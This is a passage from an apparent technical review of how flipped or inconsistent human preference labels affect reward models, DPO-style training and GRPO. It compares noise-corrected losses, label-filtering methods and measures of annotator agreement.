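A third kind of corruption samples labels from the Bradley-Terry model itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, labeled 300,000 pairs using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. The response with the higher reward was always preferred in the noiseless version. For the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

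These errors fall mostly on pairs with similar rewards, and because they follow the Bradley-Terry model, they don't shrink the reward gaps that maximum likelihood should recover. Changing a third of the labels this way is therefore much less harmful than flipping labels uniformly at the same rate.

Aouad and colleagues then measured how the best achievable true reward improved with the number of comparisons, M. It rose roughly linearly with √(log M), both with and without noise. For their smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. On the noisy labels, a line in log M fitted equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Both forms imply strongly diminishing returns, which helps explain why losing much of the information in a large dataset can reduce the achievable reward only slightly.

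### Flipping close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, and the results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. For the smaller model, flipping small-gap pairs changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs relative to the clean model, compared with 23% for large-gap pairs. The 40% figure is almost as high as the one for flipping 50% of labels at random.

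Wu's explanation is that close pairs provide a disproportionate share of the learning signal. Close pairs do have more weight in the gradient when the labels are correct, but the harm from a flip depends on how much the gradient changes. A label with gap g and difference vector d contributes (1 − σ(g))d before the flip and −σ(g)d after it, so the change is −d whatever the gap. Measured along the fitted weights θ, the change is −θ·d = −g. Flips on clear pairs should therefore shrink a linear reward most, and flips on near-ties should hardly affect its size. The simulated-robot experiments of Bukharin and colleagues and of Li and colleagues mostly support this calculation.

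In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average. New reward models trained only on the pairs with the lowest averages did worse than chance on held-out data, and reversing the labels on those pairs improved the models' performance. In the held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of pairs with averages near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest.

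The two experiments may have flipped different kinds of pairs. Wang and colleagues sorted by signed gaps, so their lowest group contained labels that were probably wrong. Wu does not define the gap used for sorting. If it was signed, the lowest 30% would consist largely of labels that contradict the clean model, and flipping them should have helped. If it was absolute, the lowest 30% would be near-ties, and flipping them should have done little. Wu's pattern is roughly what the linear theory predicts with the two conditions swapped. Until someone replicates Wu's result with a stated definition, it is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are especially dangerous.

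### Higher scores without better responses

In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 without flips to 0.29 at a 30% flip rate. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, reached 0.39. Labels flipped half the time contain no systematic information about length, so this ordering must come from the pretrained model, the training procedure or chance. The result shows that a reward model trained on noise can still tend to score longer responses higher.

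Wu tested how flipped labels affect best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu used each corrupted reward model to select from up to 64 of them, then scored the selected response with the clean reward model. When the clean reward model made the selection, the score improved by 0.335. The improvement shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% it was effectively zero.

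The corrupted models' own scores nevertheless rose with N at every flip rate, including 50%, because the maximum of a larger sample is higher on average. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who tracks only the reward used for selection will therefore see it rise whether or not the responses improve.

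The 0.335 figure is probably too favourable, because the same kind of clean model both selected and judged the responses. The lack of gain at 50% is more informative, because favouring longer responses did not improve even the clean model's score.

### When the size of the gap matters

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so halving every gap between them leaves the winner unchanged. The losses in Wu's selection test therefore come from altered rankings. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, however small its gaps.

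In reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, the scale of the reward matters because the optimal policy depends on r/β. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can therefore agree on every ranking and still produce different policies. For example, if the starting model gives two responses equal probability and β is 1, a reward gap of 2 raises the probability of the higher-scoring response to 88%, while a gap of 1 raises it to 73%.

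*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect in a simulated training run with exact gradients. When the reward shrank but the penalty did not, training levelled off at a much lower reward. When the reward grew, the intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell as the policy moved too far from its starting point. A different learning rate cannot fix either problem because it does not restore the original balance between reward and penalty.

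Lowering β can't fully undo the effect of flipped labels, because flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 30%, a β low enough to restore the effect of a true gap of 0.5 makes a true gap of 4 act like a gap of about 2.1. The policy then avoids terrible responses too weakly relative to its preference between two good ones.

Without a KL penalty, shrinking the reward gaps leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can slow training. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward's variance across the policy's responses. Halving every gap cuts the variance to a quarter and raises the bound by a factor of about 1.6. A higher learning rate or a rescaled reward can offset the slowdown.

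#### Rewards normalised within each prompt

Many developers rescale rewards automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the division distinguishes GRPO from methods that only subtract a baseline. The division cancels any uniform shrinkage of the rewards, so the shrinkage does not change their balance with a KL penalty.

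The division also enlarges differences that should stay small. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group of eight responses in which seven have the same reward and one is slightly higher. After normalisation, the higher one gets 2.47 and each of the others −0.35, just as if it were the only correct answer. Even if the original difference was noise, the policy receives a full-strength update towards that response. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on a prompt.

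Normalisation therefore makes a nearly zero reward more dangerous. With a fixed KL penalty, such a reward leaves the policy close to its starting point, but under GRPO it pushes the policy as hard as an accurate reward would, unless every response in the group gets exactly the same reward. GRPO training on a reward model like Wu's with 50% of labels flipped would probably make responses longer, although Wu did not train a policy on that model.

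### Policies trained on imperfect rewards

Razin and colleagues trained language models on rewards of varying quality. One large reward model supplied the true rewards, and five smaller ones learned from its preferences. These five correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. A sixth reward ranked every pair correctly, but they had compressed the gaps between its values. They put all six on the same overall scale and used each to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters.

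True reward rose more slowly under the reward model that ranked responses perfectly than under the less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one round of training had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Six models is a small sample, and one of them was built to have low variance. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

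Random flips do not necessarily cause the same slowdown. The compressed reward still varied little across the policy's likely responses after rescaling. By contrast, flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so restoring the overall spread leaves similar responses relatively further apart than they were before the flips. The main harm from flips in that setting is more likely to be wrong rankings.

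*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, for policies trained with a Bradley-Terry style reward, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved both the quality of responses (measured by win rates on two benchmarks) and their diversity. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. This supports the view that small, noisy reward gaps do harm when training enlarges them.

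Noise can also enter each time the system scores a response. This noise widens the spread of rewards within a group without adding information, so dividing by the standard deviation weakens the useful part of the signal. Wu cites a proof in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) that corrupted rewards weaken learning in this way and lead to a strictly worse policy. A learned reward model, by contrast, gives the same response the same score every time, and training can exploit any consistent error.

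Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to preference labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model this way on HH-RLHF, with labels flipped either at random or to favour shorter responses. Once the length-based flips reached 20%, a method designed to resist noise ranked test pairs less accurately than the standard method, direct preference optimisation. Flips that all favour shorter responses don't cancel out, so the policy can learn them as if they were a real preference.

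## Noise-corrected losses and data filtering

Slack lets a reward contradict some labels without any assumption about how often labels are wrong. Other methods start from such an assumption. Some assume a flip rate and change the loss to cancel the average effect of the flips. Others look for labels that seem wrong and weaken, drop or reverse them.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

The loss on a label with reward gap g is ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) under maximum likelihood. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

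[(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε),

which subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have had. Suppose the judge's real choice has gap g. The dataset records it correctly with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the expected numerator is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−g) − εℓ(g)].

The ℓ(−g) terms cancel and leave (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g). On average, the corrected loss therefore equals the loss on the unflipped label.

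If a share q of the labels on one pair prefers A, the average corrected loss gives ℓ(g) a weight of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and ℓ(−g) a weight of (1 − q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). As long as both weights are positive, the best gap is

g = log((q − ε)/(1 − q − ε)).

Label smoothing reverses the sign of the correction. Its loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g), so each label also counts slightly in favour of the other response. The fitted probability becomes (1 − 2ε)q + ε, just as it would if a fraction ε of the labels were flipped at random. If 10% of the labels are already flipped, smoothing with ε = 0.1 has the same effect on the fit as randomly flipping another 10%.

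| Split (A to B) | Maximum likelihood | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Corrected loss, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 8 to 2 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.52 | Infinite |
| 10 to 0 | Infinite | 2.20 | No minimum |

The correction restores gaps that flips have shrunk, but it can also bring back infinite ones. With an assumed flip rate of 0.1, judges who always prefer A would produce a 9 to 1 split on average, so the fitted gap for that split is infinite. A 10 to 0 split is more lopsided than the assumed flip rate allows on average. The weight on ℓ(−g) is then −0.125, so for large gaps the loss falls by about 0.125 for every unit added to g and has no lower bound.

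A noise-corrected loss can give an infinite reward gap even when the true flip rate is known. If the true gap between A and B is 1.39 and 10% of labels are flipped, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. With ten labels, the corrected loss gives an infinite gap when A wins nine or ten, which happens about 22% of the time. Maximum likelihood without the correction gives an infinite gap only when A wins all ten, which happens 5% of the time.

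The problem is worse with one label per pair, because every pair is then unanimous. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to a label's usual gradient weight of 1 − σ(g), so at ε = 0.1 the weight never falls below 0.125. On a pair that shares no features with others, the gap grows linearly with the number of training steps rather than logarithmically. It stops growing only if the model or the length of training is limited.

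A safer way to use a known flip rate is to put it into the likelihood, as Christiano and colleagues in effect did. The loss becomes −log((1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)). It gives the same finite gaps as the corrected loss, and an infinite gap for both of the most lopsided splits. But it never falls below −log(1 − ε), and its gradient approaches zero as the gap grows. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that label smoothing minimises an upper bound on this loss.

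For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected loss has an estimation error of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) with n labels. Flips therefore raise the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², as before. The proof assumes that ε is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. They report that the corrected loss was more robust to noise than label smoothing or the uncorrected loss in tests on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF.

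### Finite gaps by design

Those tests used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is maximum likelihood with the reward replaced by one that the policy implies, β log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). When all the labels for a pair of responses agree, the estimated reward gap is therefore infinite, as in ordinary maximum likelihood, and it overrides the KL penalty however strong that penalty is.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model offers some protection, because in practice it underfits and its gaps stay finite. DPO has no such intermediate step. They propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the policy a finite target. Let h be the log of π/π0 for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one, and let τ be the strength of the KL penalty. The loss on each label is

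(h − 1/(2τ))².

If annotators prefer A in a share q of the labels, the best value of h in favour of A is (q − ½)/τ. Multiplying by τ gives an implied reward gap of q − ½, which is 0.5 for a 10 to 0 split, 0.4 for 9 to 1 and 0.1 for 6 to 4. With τ = 0.1, ten unanimous labels multiply the odds of A over B by e⁵, or about 148, and a stronger penalty (larger τ) reduces this factor.

Random flips are also easier to correct for in IPO than in DPO. A flip rate of ε turns q − ½ into (1 − 2ε)(q − ½), so every gap in IPO shrinks by the same factor. With enough labels, a developer who knows ε can undo the effect exactly by multiplying τ by 1 − 2ε. No such adjustment of β works for DPO, because its gaps shrink unevenly.

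Finite gaps haven't clearly improved responses, though. *Learning Where It Matters* compared IPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against a reference. IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO with all four base models, for example 20.3% against 26.8% with Mistral-7B-Instruct. One likely reason is that training normally stops long before DPO's gaps become extreme.

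A finite gap can also be wrong. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) constructs three-option problems in which a single label on a rarely compared option misleads both DPO and IPO. With probability at least 9.9%, the learned policy's expected reward is more than 0.15 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result holds for any strength of the KL penalty and any number of labels above one. In another construction, training starts from the best policy and makes it worse. This is the same stray-label problem that Zhu and colleagues found for maximum likelihood, but it occurs here even though the policies are bounded. Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy includes updating the labels during training so that the gradient from untrustworthy ones fades.

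### A flip chance for each label

Using a single flip rate means assuming that judges err equally often on every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate for each label with a method called FA-DPO. It uses the bounded likelihood given above, with a logistic regression that predicts ε from the average and difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implied rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the policy.

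These losses differ from the earlier ones mainly in how they treat a label to which the policy assigns a very low probability. The table gives that label's weight in the gradient at ε = 0.1.

| Fitted probability of the label | DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Likelihood with flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

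A label that strongly contradicts the policy has almost no effect under the likelihood that models flips, while the corrected loss pushes the policy towards that label harder than DPO does. The corrected loss is right only on average, so if that label is wrong, other labels have to outweigh it. If FA-DPO estimates a flip probability above one half, the label's weight becomes negative and training moves the policy away from the label.

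Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with a much clearer difference between preferred and rejected responses. To create errors, they used a random logistic model to give each label a flip probability, then flipped every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. They tuned the model to reach the desired share of flipped labels. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, correctly ranked unflipped test pairs.

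| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden, 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH Golden, 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

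With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 78.9%, and the best of five alternatives reached 66.6%.

The design of the test explains much of these very large gains. A boundary separated all the wrong labels from the right ones, so a regression that finds the boundary can restore nearly all the original data. That is why accuracy on HH Golden barely changes between 0% and 40% noise. Xu and colleagues let their method see only the length features, although the flips also depended on the other features. This handicap seems to have been mild, since the predicted flip probabilities still had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones. The corrected loss probably did so badly at 40% because it assumes scattered errors. Where every label in a region is wrong, the loss pushes the policy more strongly towards the wrong answer.

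The results without added label flips are more relevant to real data. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 4.8 points more accurate than DPO, but a language-model judge preferred the two methods' responses over the starting model's about equally often (66.9% of the time for FA-DPO and 67.0% for DPO).

The likelihood is also symmetric, so the method depends on how training starts. The expression (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) has the same value if p becomes 1 − p and ε becomes 1 − ε. A policy with every reward gap reversed therefore fits the labels just as well if the regression classifies every correct label as flipped. With length features, changing the sign of the regression's weights is enough to turn ε into 1 − ε. Xu and colleagues first warm up the regression using what the language model has already learned. On HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this warm-up and 77% to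 85% without it. Their proof that the regression converges assumes that the policy already gives the true preference probabilities.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

*Learning Where It Matters* introduces geometric anchoring, which reweights preference pairs without modelling the label errors. The method takes a small step in the policy's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin across a batch of pairs. A pair's margin is the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and the rejected response. The method then measures how much each pair's margin drops, called the anchor gap Γ, and trains the original policy with each pair weighted by βσ(γ − βΓ), where γ is a constant. Pairs whose margins drop more therefore get less weight. The idea is that a small parameter change should reduce the margin of a memorised error more than that of a preference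 supported by many similar examples.

In one test, *Learning Where It Matters* trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped at random. SimPO is a DPO variant without a reference policy, and Dr.DPO is a DPO variant designed to resist noise. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Method | Length-controlled, no added flips | Length-controlled, 20% flipped | Raw, 20% flipped |
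| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 25.1% | 24.6% |
| Dr.DPO | – | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| Geometric anchoring | 35.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |

Geometric anchoring scored highest, but on the length-controlled measure its lead over SimPO shrank from 3.6 points to 2.7 after the label flips. Most of its advantage in this test therefore has little to do with the added noise. Its 0.4-point lead over Dr.DPO is smaller than the variation between training runs.

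The weights only weakly separate flipped labels from the rest. By the end of the first pass through the data, flipped labels had 16.9% less weight than the others on average. In the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% of labels were flipped, compared with 20% overall. About 70% of these pairs therefore had unflipped labels. Reducing their weight by mistake does less harm than filtering them out, because they still influence training.

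R3M's tests on language models directly compare limiting a label's influence with deleting the label. Bukharin and colleagues added their shifts to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on two human-labelled datasets, HH-RLHF for dialogue and a set of Reddit posts for summarisation. To test filtering, they trained a DPO model on all the data, dropped pairs whose learned reward gap fell below a threshold, and trained again on the rest, which took twice the computation. They measured win rates on 800 prompts per task against the model before preference training, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge.

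| Method | Dialogue | Summarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| IPO | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| DPO after filtering | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M's shifts | 64.1% | 62.1% |

The filter did slightly better than R3M on summaries and worse than plain DPO on dialogue. Dialogue may have had few labels worth removing, which would explain this result and fit the much smaller share of labels that R3M shifted there. A filter also discards pairs whose learned gap is small because they are close or hard to learn. R3M's lead of about 4 points over DPO is suggestive but not decisive, because each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. R3M also kept its lead when Bukharin and colleagues flipped another 10% or 20% of labels at random, though the lead was clearer on summaries.

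### Dropping or reversing labels

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, checks each label against the reward model's predictions for similar examples. It uses scores for single responses instead of pairwise comparisons. Optimal transport, a way to match two collections with the smallest total mismatch, matches the labelled examples to predictions. The mismatch between label i and prediction j is the squared distance between the two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) plus the loss between the label and the prediction. A label that disagrees with the predictions for every similar text therefore has a large mismatch with every prediction.

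SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data, whereas ordinary optimal transport must match all of it. The labels that match worst therefore drop out, and the reward model trains on the remaining matches. SelectiveRM recomputes the matches at every step, so a dropped label can return.

The paper converted the scores in three datasets to good or bad, flipped some of the training labels, and compared SelectiveRM with 15 methods for learning from noisy labels. The table gives the mean squared error on unflipped test labels.

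| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best alternative | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without embeddings | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving labels out. Without the embeddings, the method matches scores regardless of what the texts say, and it still achieves at least four fifths of the gain on every dataset. The test conditions also help, because the reward model was a small network on top of embeddings from an existing preference-trained reward model, and these already contained much information about which responses people like. The best κ was about one minus the flip rate, so a developer still needs an estimate of that rate.

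The better reward model led to somewhat safer policies. After GRPO training with Qwen2.5-7B, safety scores on three benchmarks rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) object that filtering wastes information, because a label known to be reversed is as useful as a correct one. Their method treats each label as a mixture of three cases: correct, flipped, or a tie. It takes the implied reward gap, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation to give a score z. A high z puts more weight on "correct", a low z on "flipped", and a z near zero on "tie". The loss uses these weights to combine ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a penalty on large gaps. As in FA-DPO, training begins with a warm-up, here on plain DPO.

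Cho and colleagues flipped 5% to 30% of UltraFeedback labels at random and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the resulting data. They then used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped data.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dr.DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| ROPO (a noise-aware loss with filtering) | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
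| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

The comparison used the Vicuna benchmark, which has only 80 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of about 5 points. This error explains how both ROPO and PLC-DPO could appear to improve as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 20%. Vicuna was also the benchmark where PLC-DPO did best without added flips. On two of the other six benchmarks, the same small model did worse with PLC-DPO than with plain DPO.

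Over a broader set of 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO, compared with 55.5% for the runner-up. Cho and colleagues call the runner-up rDPO, which usually means the flip-corrected loss, but they cite a paper on length bias for it, so it may be a different method. Much of PLC-DPO's gain comes from reversing labels. On four benchmarks, its average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the flipped case, but only to 57.6% without the tie case.

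The weights are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, and Cho and colleagues warn against using them to audit the data. The method subtracts the running average, so when the policy agrees with a label by less than usual, the method counts this as evidence that the label was flipped. In tests, the average weight on "flipped" was 26.5% when 5% of labels were corrupted and 47.0% when 30% were.

### Errors or minority views

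All of these methods need a way to distinguish wrong labels from unpopular ones. Xu and colleagues assume that noise comes from outside influences such as distraction, and that people's real intentions follow one Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, any judge whose values differ from the majority's is a source of noise.

Anonymous labels often can't show whether disagreement comes from random error or sincere differences in values. Suppose 90% of judges have a reward gap of Δ on each pair, and the other 10% sincerely hold the opposite values, with a gap of −Δ. The share of labels for the majority's choice is 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.1σ(−Δ). Random flips at ε = 0.1 would produce the same share if every judge had a gap of Δ. This is true for every pair, so more labels or a better spread of pairs can't separate the two explanations. With ε set to 0.1, the corrected loss recovers the majority's rewards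 and gives the minority no influence.

Reversing a label can be harsher than deleting it, because if PLC-DPO classifies a sincere minority label as a flip, that judge's vote counts for the other side. Cho and colleagues handle ambiguity with a tie case, which is meant to stop training from forcing a preference on a disputed pair. In their test on MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the average tie weight was 8.1% when people were unanimous, 9.0% when they diverged, and 10.0% when most called the pair a tie. The weight rises with ambiguity, as it should, but the differences are far too small to protect a minority.

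*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* acknowledges a related limit. Its method, SelectiveRM, assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar examples more than wrong ones do, and the paper warns that this can fail when errors are systematic. The assumption can also fail when there are no errors, because a few judges with specialist knowledge, or users with an uncommon need, will have good reasons to disagree with the labels on similar examples. In the earlier example of the college assistant, such a filter would tend to drop the labels from students who need to know about the Pell Grant.

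The best reply is that many apparent errors are real, and ignoring them also does harm because maximum likelihood gives careless labels as much weight as careful ones. The gentler methods also limit the damage from misclassifying a label, since geometric anchoring removed only about a sixth of the weight from flipped labels. IPO does not identify errors at all. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a preference probability as the share of people who prefer a response, so dissenters reduce the gap in proportion to their number.

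None of the trials could have detected harm to a minority. They scored the methods against the original labels or a single judge model, and a method that overrides dissenters scores no worse on either measure. Xu and colleagues also removed pairs with close scores before flipping labels, and people seem most likely to disagree on those pairs.

Recording who gave each label would help more than a better loss. Under random flips at ε = 0.1, a judge who dissents on one easy pair has about a 10% chance of dissenting on the next, while a judge with opposite values dissents on nearly all of them. In this case, a few judgements from each person are enough to distinguish random errors from opposite values. A developer can then correct the errors and decide separately how much weight to give the minority.

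## How inconsistent real preference labels are

Methods that correct for a flip rate need an estimate of how often real labels are wrong, but no dataset records the judgement that each label should have captured. Researchers instead check whether two people choose the same response, whether one person makes the same choice again days later, and whether a model trained on the other labels predicts a given label. The results differ widely because each check measures a different mixture of mistakes, indifference and taste.

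### Agreement between judges

Two judges who choose between two options by tossing coins agree half the time on average, so researchers usually report agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance and can be used with more than two judges.

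How much annotators agree depends heavily on the task. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths on four set criteria and reached a kappa of 0.71. Long research reports are harder to compare. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, with a kappa of 0.43 overall, 0.50 on law and 0.35 on the arts. On open-ended research proposals, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.24.

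Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied judgements of ordinary chatbot responses. They used MultiPref, which has four judgements on each of 10,000 pairs, and the unfiltered labels of HelpSteer2, which has three to five on each of 12,000. Agreement between judges, measured by a kappa that penalises large differences in preference strength more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, judges favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Judges had clear preferences for opposite responses in 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

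Judges often disagree about whether one answer is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. The analysis excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, and when two people both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68. Without a tie option, indifferent judges have to pick a side, and two of them will contradict each other about half the time.

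If each label is independently wrong with probability ε, two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate is then a = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2.

The table applies this formula to four agreement rates. The first comes from *TaP* (2025), in which people labelled 300 sampled items. The last comes from Wu, who asked 50 online participants to each judge 20 pairs from HH-RLHF and compared their choices with the existing labels.

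| Labels compared | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people in *TaP* | About 80% | 11% |
| Two experts on research reports | 71.4% | 17% |
| HH-RLHF annotators and the dataset's researchers | 63% | 25% |
| HH-RLHF labels and Wu's participants | 56.1% | 33% |

Wu's estimate that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong is based on the 63% agreement between annotators and researchers reported in the paper that introduced the dataset. The estimate looks too low, because it implies that the researchers were wrong on about a third of the pairs. If both groups were equally reliable, the annotators' error rate would be 25%, and if the researchers never erred, it would be 37%. HH-RLHF may be an unusually poor case. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) attributes the low quality of early datasets like this one to weak models and to crowd workers with limited quality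 control.

### What judges disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and recorded the possible causes of each dispute. The table lists the causes they found in at least 10% of the disputes in either dataset. One dispute can have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
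| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is indirect. Their list of causes has no category for an annotator who misread a response or clicked the wrong button, and a careless label on two responses of different lengths would look like a dispute about length. The researchers who assigned the causes also agreed only moderately, with kappas just below 0.6.

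Many prompts have more than one good answer. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, drew 25 pairs of responses from each of six datasets and asked three people to classify them. Of the 150 prompts, 106 allowed several correct answers, and in 26 pairs the two responses were paraphrases. The same people estimated how many of ten users would prefer each response. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The correlation was almost the same whether or not the responses were paraphrases.

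### The same judge on another day

If judges disagreed only because of stable differences in taste, they would always repeat their own earlier choices, whereas purely random errors would make them contradict their own earlier labels as often as they contradict each other's.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people give the same preference label twice. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

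On the second judgment, participants preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The scale included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. If all of them were reversals, the implied flip rate would be 20%, slightly more than between the experts on research reports, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. With only 75 comparisons, the 68.0% has a sampling error of about 5 points. Still, these participants were judging answers to their own questions, so their inconsistency is a reason to doubt that most disagreements reflect fixed tastes.

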